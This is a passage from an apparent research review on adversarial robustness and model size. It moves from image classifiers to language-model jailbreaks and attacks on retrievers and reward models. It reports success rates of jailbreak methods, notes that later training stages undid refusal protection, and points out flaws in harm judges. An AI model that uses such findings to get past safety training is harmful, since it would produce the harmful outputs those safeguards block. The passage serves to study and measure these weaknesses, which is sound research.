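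Any attack gives only a lower bound on a network's robust error, because it may miss some errors. If the loss is nearly flat around an image, its gradient gives a poor direction to search in, and the search can stop before it reaches an error. A badly chosen step size can have the same effect. Wu and colleagues found that projected gradient descent was less effective with the step size of 0.003 used in earlier work than with 0.007. If an attack fails more often on networks of one size, it creates a false trend between network size and robust error.

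Ford and colleagues describe several published ImageNet defences that seemed to work because they left gradient-based attacks with no useful gradient. Stronger attacks later broke them. A real increase in the distance to the errors would have improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. None of these defences improved it, so a simple noise test would have exposed them.

Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, suggest that earlier studies may have disagreed about large networks because their attacks were unreliable. Some of those studies found that wider networks were more robust, but they relied on projected gradient descent without checking whether the attack worked.

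### Widening a network during ordinary training

Gupta and colleagues tested this suspicion on networks trained in the ordinary way. They built three kinds of network in ten widths each, keeping the depth, training images and training settings fixed. They trained two kinds on MNIST and the third, a residual network, on CIFAR-10. They attacked 1,000 test images per network with projected gradient descent over a range of budgets, then repeated the evaluation with AutoAttack. They also ran a tool that checks for six known ways a gradient-based attack can fail.

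Large networks had clearly lower robust error than small ones in all three designs. AutoAttack gave the same ordering, and the tool found no failures. Weak attacks therefore do not explain the earlier reports that wider networks are more robust, at least in these settings. The disagreement may have a simpler source, because some of the work that Gupta and colleagues list as opposing evidence measured something else. For example, a study by Sagawa and colleagues concerns large models that rely on misleading features such as an image's background.

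Wider networks also made fewer clean errors, which by itself lowers robust error, but robustness kept improving at sizes where clean accuracy had stopped improving. Gupta and colleagues also estimated how steeply each network's output can change. The estimate fell as robust accuracy rose in the residual and fully connected networks, but the paper does not report this pattern for the convolutional network. Von Berg and colleagues likewise found that the distance to the boundary grows with width.

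These gains matter mostly at small budgets. At 8/255, the ordinary network in Carmon and colleagues' control experiment had zero robust accuracy. Widening an ordinary network makes its errors somewhat harder to reach but does not replace adversarial training.

### More images, real and synthetic

Data has a large effect when training is adversarial, as Carmon and colleagues showed by adding 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues used the same images and tested their networks with AutoAttack, so we can use their figures to roughly compare the effects of data and width. A 34-layer network of width 10 had a robust accuracy of 54.7% without the extra images. A 28-layer network of the same width reached 60.0% with them, and doubling its width raised this to 61.8%.

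At this size, ten times as many images added about five points, and four times as many weights added about two. Width still helps when images are less scarce, which would be unexpected if extra parameters mainly gave a network more ways to fit a small training set badly.

Bartoldson and colleagues extended the comparison to much larger training sets, mostly of synthetic images from generative models. They varied the size of the network and the number and quality of the images, then fitted scaling laws to the resulting robust accuracies. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, a score of how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, summarise the results as showing that robustness improves with both network size and data, and that poor synthetic images limit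 what further scaling can achieve.

Under the fitted laws, robust accuracy rises slowly towards the plateau near 90%, and Bartoldson and colleagues consider it impractical to go far beyond their 74% by scaling. Unlike the width experiments, these laws don't isolate the effect of parameters, because the data and the network grow together. But they show no sign of a size beyond which adversarially trained networks get worse.

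There is less evidence for larger photographs, but it shows the same pattern. Zimmerli and colleagues report that Singh, Croce and Hein found in 2023 that larger models generally had higher robust accuracy on ImageNet under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, again measured with AutoAttack.

### A scaling law for masks and corruptions

Zimmerli and colleagues also compared 36 existing image models, which had between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters and were trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after someone alters them. This comparison is not evidence about small worst-case perturbations, though readers could easily mistake it for that.

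Across the 36 models, the average attack success rate fell by 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The fitted line gives 42% for ResNet50, which has 25.6 million parameters, and 20% for DINOv2-G, which has 1.14 billion. The measured rate for DINOv2-G was much lower, at 10.3%.

The rate fell by only 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training images, and most of this drop seems to be due to model size, since larger models usually had more training data (a correlation of 0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of size was still 12.5 points, but the effect of data shrank to 0.46 points.

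The comparison didn't control for any of the factors, so architecture and training method also varied from model to model. The four DINOv2 models give a cleaner comparison because they were all trained on the same collection of 142 million images. They ranged from 23 million to 1.14 billion parameters, and the larger ones were more robust. Data quality also mattered. DINOv2-G, trained on this carefully selected collection, matched or slightly beat models trained on 155 times as many web images.

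The "attacks" in this average are random changes in colour and brightness, geometric masks, objects pasted into the picture, standard corruptions such as blur, and artistic renderings. The size of the change is not limited, and none of the attacks uses a model's gradients to find its weaknesses. A model can therefore classify masked and blurred images well and still fail under a tiny perturbation designed to fool it.

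Robustness to small attacks can improve while robustness to corruption worsens. In tests by Ford and colleagues, adversarial training improved a CIFAR-10 network's resistance to small perturbations but lowered its accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast from 85% to 55%. Zimmerli and colleagues leave to future work whether their trends hold for gradient-based attacks.

### Predictions from the solvable models

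In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the best penalty grew from 9 to 12 to 18 as the network widened. Donhauser and colleagues had similarly found that the best ridge penalty in linear regression grows with $d/n$. The penalties differ, but both limit how far a model can use its extra freedom. Wu and colleagues also propose a faster way to choose their penalty, $\lambda$. They tune it on a narrow network, record the balance between that network's clean loss and its loss from attacks, and adjust $\lambda$ in the wide network to keep the same balance. For the widest network, this took 50 hours of computing instead of 192 and gave the same robust accuracy as a full search.

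Training for too long also hurts real networks, as the results on interpolation and early stopping suggest. Rice and colleagues described in 2020 how robust accuracy on test images can fall late in adversarial training. Wu and colleagues traced most of this drop to images whose predicted label became easier to change, while performance on clean images held up. According to *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026), Fu and Wang later showed that prolonged adversarial training eventually reduces robustness.

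In the random-features model of Hassani and Javanmard, robustness under weak attacks peaks at a finite number of parameters per training example. WideResNets with about 9, 230 and 920 weights per training image show no such peak when the penalty is tuned separately for each network. The ratio $N/n$ of parameters to training examples therefore can't predict a real network's robustness by itself. This doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns regression with a fixed first layer and no tuned penalty.

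The harm from benign overfitting is harder to judge. Ordinary image networks are accurate but not very robust, much like the linear models that fit label noise using weak coordinates. Adding parameters to those linear models need not increase the harm, so the improvement with width that Gupta and colleagues found is compatible with harm from benign overfitting. Hao and Zhang's extension to wide networks is not a strong test either. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* points out that the extension's assumptions effectively reduce the network to a linear model.

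## Tests on language models and jailbreaks

A chatbot with safety training in effect classifies requests by complying with some and refusing others. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets it to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Several groups have measured whether larger language models are easier to jailbreak. Their results may not test the theory so far, because the theorems assume a distribution of inputs, a distance between them, a perturbation budget and a true label, and a jailbreak may have none of these.

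Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, give a formal definition. The attacker turns a harmful prompt $P$ into a new prompt $T(P)$, the model $M$ responds, and a judge decides whether the response does what $P$ asked:

$$\text{Judge}\big(M(T(P)),\,P\big)=\text{true}.$$

Here $T$ can be any function from prompts to prompts, and the definition does not limit how far $T(P)$ may be from $P$. The attacker on a Gaussian input, by contrast, could only add a $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$.

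### From Gaussian inputs to prompts

Robust error is a probability over random inputs. Jailbreak studies instead report an attack success rate on a list of harmful requests that someone wrote or collected, so the rate depends on which requests are on the list. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, used 70 questions in 14 categories. The average success rate was at least 50% for categories such as fraud and illegal activity, but below 35% for health advice.

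The isoperimetric bounds also depend on a classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs. If a chatbot refuses every harmful request in ordinary wording and fails only on strings that no normal user would type, that rate is zero and the bounds imply nothing about how easily it can be attacked.

Distance is even harder to define, because a language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a token can't be changed by a small amount. We could count how many tokens the attacker changes, as Mahloujifar and colleagues counted coordinates, but their theorem assumes that the coordinates are independent, and neighbouring words are not. The count is also a poor guide to meaning, since adding "not" can reverse a request and a paraphrase can replace nearly every token without changing what is requested.

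Some attacks do limit the size of the change. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) mainly uses attacks that add a string of ten tokens without changing the original text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about $10^{47}$ such strings, far too many to try, so the result depends on how long the attacker searches. Researchers therefore usually limit the number of queries or the amount of computation, whereas the theory limits the size of the change.

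The size of that cap can determine whether a defence appears to work. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked a retriever, a model that finds passages relevant to a query. A modest search with up to 128 edits succeeded 72% of the time against the ordinary model and 9% of the time after adversarial training. With a wider search and up to 512 edits, the rates rose to 99.7% and 78%.

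### Who decides what is harmful?

A coin toss sets the label in the two-Gaussian model, but someone has to judge whether a chatbot's response is harmful, and reasonable judges can disagree widely. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) used a language model to grade the responses of seven chatbots. For attacks that disguise the text of a request, the grader rated 62.3% of responses harmful or partly harmful, but only 7.1% fully harmful. The grader, Phi-4-14B, was also one of the seven chatbots. Nobody had validated its grades against human labels, and a first check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm.

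They also tried a simpler judge that looks for standard refusal phrases. It measured an attack success rate of 40.8% against Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 18.4% from the language-model judge. Much of this gap arose because the list of phrases used straight apostrophes, so the simpler judge counted at least 49 of Llama's refusals with curly apostrophes as successful attacks.

There are two ways to avoid the problem. Howe and colleagues mostly studied classification, such as deciding whether an email is spam, where the correct answer is known. Two of their six tasks are constructed so that the added string can't change the answer, and for the others they checked a random sample by hand. Their attacks are therefore label-preserving, at least as far as the sample shows. Tamber and colleagues use ranking errors instead. An attack on a retriever succeeds if an irrelevant passage ranks first, and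 an attack on a reward model (which scores chatbot responses during training) succeeds if a response that people rejected outscores the one they preferred. This method doesn't require a definition of harm, although several hundred edits may change a response a good deal.

### Perturbing embeddings and images

Distance and budget do make sense inside a language model, because the model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. One can perturb these vectors within an $\ell_2$ ball, just like Gaussian inputs. Tamber and colleagues did this as a form of adversarial training. A perturbed vector usually doesn't match any token, so someone typing into a chat window can't carry out this attack. Replacing one token with another may also move the vector well outside the ball.

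The protection carried over only weakly to edits of the text itself. In a reward model with 3 billion parameters, embedding training lowered the success rate of gradient-guided token swaps from 95.3% to 92.7% and raised the average number of edits from 94 to 123. Training directly on such swaps lowered the success rate to 68.3%.

Image attacks on multimodal models, which read pictures as well as text, fit the theory more closely. Pixels vary almost continuously, and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 means the same as it does for an image classifier. If a harmful request is in the text and the attacker changes only the picture, the request stays just as harmful, so the attack preserves the label. A judge still has to decide whether the response is harmful, and the distribution of pictures and requests is still unknown. None of the size comparisons below uses images in this way.

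### A transformer that learns Gaussian mixtures from its prompt

A theorem from October 2026 connects the two-Gaussian model to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* studies in-context learning, in which a transformer learns a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. The prompt holds $m$ labelled examples from a mixture of two Gaussians, followed by one input to classify. The attacker can move that input by an $\ell_2$ distance less than $\|\mu\|_2$ but can't change the examples.

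Every task uses the same mixture in a new random orientation. The transformer can therefore learn the mixture's shape during training, but must infer each task's orientation from the prompt. The transformer uses linear attention, a simplified form of attention without the usual softmax.

Two averages over the examples contain what it needs. The average of $y\,x$ approaches the class mean $\mu$, and the average of $x\,x^\top$ approaches $\Sigma+\mu\mu^\top$. The first layer can compute a multiple of $\mu$, and each further layer can multiply by the second average once more. With $L$ layers the transformer can thus build its classifier's weights from

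$$\mu,\ \Sigma\mu,\ \dots,\ \Sigma^{L-1}\mu.$$

The robust optimum $(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$ is a combination of these vectors if $L$ is at least $r$, the number of different noise variances among the directions in which $\mu$ has a component.

In the earlier example with $\mu=(2,0.3)$ and noise variances of 1 and 0.01, $r$ is 2, so two layers are enough. The ordinary optimum points along $\mu-0.99\,\Sigma\mu$, and the robust optimum for $\varepsilon=0.3$ points along $\mu-0.92\,\Sigma\mu$. Both transformers use the same two vectors, so adversarial training only has to change the coefficient of $\Sigma\mu$.

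The theorem assumes that $L\ge r$ and that training finds the weights, within some bound, that minimise the adversarial loss over $T$ tasks. With high probability, the robust error on a new task is then above the Bayes-optimal level by at most the order of

$$\frac1{\sqrt T}+\frac1m.$$

The transformer reaches the optimum from clean examples, without any adversarial training on the new task. Ordinary training never reaches it when $r\ge2$, even with unlimited tasks and examples, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the failure. The number of parameters doesn't explain it either, since the same transformer succeeds with a different training objective.

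Robustness reduces clean accuracy somewhat here too, and the paper proves that under mild conditions this reduction remains with unlimited data. Robust classification also needs about $\sqrt d$ examples in the prompt to come within a fixed distance of its optimum, while ordinary classification needs only one to come equally close to its own, as in the theorems of Schmidt and colleagues.

The paper also tests six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention on pairs of image classes that they had not met in training:

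| Images | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | Ordinary | 77.4% | 27.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Ordinary | 78.0% | 23.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Adversarial | 74.6% | 62.4% |

The gains in robust accuracy are large. The loss of clean accuracy on Caltech-256 is about as large as the variation between training runs, so only the loss on Tiny ImageNet is clear.

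This setting is much simpler than a deployed chatbot's. The tasks differ only by a rotation. The attacker makes a bounded change to a vector of numbers, while a jailbreak changes the text of the prompt, often all of it. Every input has a label, but a chatbot has no list of labelled examples showing which requests to refuse. The proof that gradient-based training finds the optimum covers only two layers and $r\le2$, with one trained matrix. The theorem also gives no reason to expect larger models to be more fragile, because it requires a minimum depth and holds for any greater depth.

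### Size without safety training

Howe and colleagues ran the cleanest size comparison, using Pythia, a family of language models with the same design and training text of about 300 billion tokens. They turned ten of these models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, into classifiers, using 20,000 examples for each task. $N$ therefore changes by a factor of 1,500 while the data stays the same. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had classified the example correctly beforehand, so a small model's ordinary mistakes don't inflate its attack success rate.

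Larger models were often harder to attack, but not on every task. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, a gradient-guided attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, the attack succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. Size had no visible effect on the attack's success when the task was to compare the lengths of two words.

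The trends were weaker in Qwen2.5, a newer family of models, tested at sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Size seemed to help with classifying film reviews and judging whether responses were harmless, but not with detecting spam. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen's very large training set, much of it written by larger models, narrows the gap between small and large models. They did not test this by varying the training set.

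Results for reward models are similarly uneven. Tamber and colleagues compared three models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, all trained on 26 million pairs of responses and, as far as the researchers know, without adversarial training. The table gives attack success rates. In the last column, an attack succeeds if adding an unrelated sentence to a good response raises its score.

| Parameters | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps that fit the context | Unrelated sentence |
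|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |

The middle model resists the first three attacks best, but three models are too few to establish an optimal size like the optimal $N/n$ in the random-features model. The largest model also started from Llama 3.1 and the other two from Llama 3.2, so they differ in earlier training as well as size. Tamber and colleagues found that neither the accuracy nor the size of a reward model was reliably associated with its robustness.

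### Larger models also understand more attacks

A jailbreak works only if the chatbot can follow it, a complication that has no counterpart in the Gaussian model. Wang and colleagues tested 59 small chatbots from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, against 12 kinds of attack. They measured trends with Spearman's $\rho$, a correlation between rankings that runs from $-1$ to $+1$. A positive value here means larger models are easier to attack.

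Averaged over all attacks, $\rho$ was $+0.11$ ($p=0.51$), so there was no clear trend. But for AutoDAN and SimpleAdaptive, two attacks whose prompts are meaningful text, $\rho$ was $+0.44$ and $+0.50$, both significant after correction for multiple tests. Wang and colleagues attribute this to capability, because the smallest models tend to lose track of a complicated prompt and give an irrelevant answer, which counts as a failed attack. They confirmed that the model families most resistant to complicated attacks also gave the least relevant responses.

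Averages can hide these opposite effects. The table gives Wang and colleagues' success rates for the Qwen3 family, including a larger model they tested for comparison.

| Parameters | Plain harmful request | SimpleAdaptive | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 36% | 41% | 45% |
| 1.7 billion | 24% | 60% | 50% |
| 4 billion | 23% | 70% | 41% |
| 14 billion | 20% | 96% | 41% |

As the model grows, it refuses plain requests more often, but SimpleAdaptive succeeds much more often, and the average success rate across attacks barely changes. A study that used only one of these attacks could report that growth makes the model either less or more vulnerable, depending on the attack.

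A low success rate can thus mean that a model is incapable rather than robust. Ideally we would count only the requests that a model could carry out if it didn't refuse, much as Howe and colleagues counted only examples that the model got right. This is difficult with a chatbot, because a refusal doesn't show whether it could have carried out the request.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, found another difference between attacks in tests on Qwen2.5 chatbots with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. With up to ten queries per request, the success rate of a gradient-guided attack fell from 99% on the smallest model to 81% on the middle one and 73% on the largest. The rate for attacks that use ready-made templates fell only from 99% to 98% and 94%, and the rate for attacks in which another language model rewrites the prompt stayed at 97% or above.

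Between the smallest and the largest model, the computing an attacker needs to succeed on half of the requests rose twentyfold for the gradient-guided attack but only 2.8-fold for templates. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so querying it takes about 15 times as much computing, which accounts for most of the twentyfold increase. That part of the increase matters to an attacker who pays for the computing, but it isn't robustness in the sense of the theory.

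### A correlation from seven chatbots

Niloy and Rahaman report a correlation of $\rho=-0.64$ between size and attack success for seven chatbots with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, so attacks tended to succeed less often on the larger models. They conclude that size does not significantly predict robustness ($p=0.12$), which is correct but does not show that size has no effect. A correlation of $-0.64$ would be strong if it were real, and seven models are too few to tell whether it is.

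The sign of the correlation also depends on which of the judge's ratings count as successes. The correlation is $-0.64$ when partly harmful responses are included, but the published rates give $+0.32$ when only fully harmful responses count. Neither figure is reliable, since most chatbots gave only a handful of fully harmful responses to the 250 prompts.

The differences between chatbots of similar size are more striking than the trend. The success rate was 62.0% for Mistral-7B, 29.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and 17.2% for Llama-3-8B. These models come from different companies and differ in their training data and amount of safety training. A comparison that mixes model families can show a size trend just because one company trains its larger models more carefully.

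### Changing the training and keeping the size

The effect of safety training is easier to see when the number of parameters stays the same. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested four versions of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers released a version after each stage of training. The base model only predicts text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to produce responses like a set of good examples, preference optimisation trains it to favour the better of two responses, and finally reinforcement learning rewards it for answers that a program can check.

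| Version of Tulu 3 | Gradient-guided attack | Rewritten prompts | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| After preference optimisation | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The success rate of templates varies between 50% and 100% for models of the same size, far more than it did between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 chatbots. The later training stages undid much of the protection from the first. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained few attacks and that the final rewards did little to reinforce refusals, but they did not test this.

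Wang and colleagues saw the same thing in smaller models. In MiniCPM-2B, preference optimisation raised the average success rate from 42% to 61%. Across seven releases of TinyLlama's 1.1-billion-parameter chat model, the average ranged from 26% to 59%.

Safety training can help against one attack and hurt against another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version given further reinforcement learning for safety. The success rate of rewritten prompts was 98% against the original and 75% against the safety-trained version, while that of the gradient-guided attack rose from 36% to 67%. The safety training used natural-language prompts, which look nothing like the strings that a gradient search finds.

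In these studies, which cover models of up to 14 billion parameters, a chatbot's size matters less than how its developers trained it. The largest deployed models may behave differently.

### Is there a shortage of safety examples?

In a chatbot, the closest counterpart of sample-limited vulnerability is a shortage of safety examples. Each example pairs a harmful request, which may or may not contain an attack, with the right response. One could measure the effect of this shortage by training copies of the same model for the same number of steps on different numbers of distinct safety examples, then testing every copy with the same attacks. None of these studies ran this experiment on a language model.

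Howe and colleagues came closest when they adversarially trained classifiers. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 attacked examples to a pool, and trained on a mixture of 1,000 clean and attacked examples. On several tasks the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, or 1,000 attacked examples. With more rounds it fell below 5% for models of every size.

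Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computing overall because each round required more. This agrees with the experiments on widening image classifiers during adversarial training, but not with the random-features model, in which very large networks became less robust.

But a model that goes through more rounds sees more examples, trains for more steps, and faces newer attacks that fit its current weaknesses. The improvement over the rounds therefore mixes all three effects, and the experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of examples.

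For every model size that Howe and colleagues studied, when the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, an attacker could keep a 2% success rate by using less than twice as much compute as before. Larger models took more compute to attack after the same amount of defensive compute. If that trend continued, defence would eventually take less compute than attack, but this extrapolates beyond the sizes they tested.

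Wang and colleagues found that models trained on more text resisted plain harmful requests better ($\rho=-0.49$), but did not resist the more advanced attacks any better. This evidence on data is less direct because the text was general training text rather than safety examples, and the models differed in many other ways.

Two reward models in Tamber and colleagues' work allow a closer comparison because both started from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. One was trained on a collection that included 80,000 Skywork pairs, the other on Skywork's later set of 26 million pairs. Gradient-guided swaps succeeded against the first 95% of the time, after 94 edits on average, and against the second 68% of the time, after 308 edits on average. More ordinary data may have made the reward model more robust. But data quality and the training recipe also differed, so we can't attribute the difference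 to the number of pairs alone.

In the safety-trained version of Qwen3-4B, the amount of computation an attacker needed varied about fivefold between categories of harm, with harassment needing the most and cybercrime the least. Ehghaghi and colleagues think the likely cause is that some categories have more than three times as many examples in safety datasets as others. Some kinds of request may also be harder to recognise as harmful. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to add examples to the weak categories and see whether the difference disappears.

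Training on more examples of a known attack may not help against a new one. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers on attacks that add tokens to the end of the text, then tested them with the tokens elsewhere. When the tokens came slightly before the end, the larger models kept most of their robustness and the smaller ones kept less. When they came at the very beginning, no model was reliably robust. In the Gaussian theory, the attacker chooses from a known set of perturbations and the defender can train against all of them, whereas a jailbreak can fall outside any set the defender has thought of.
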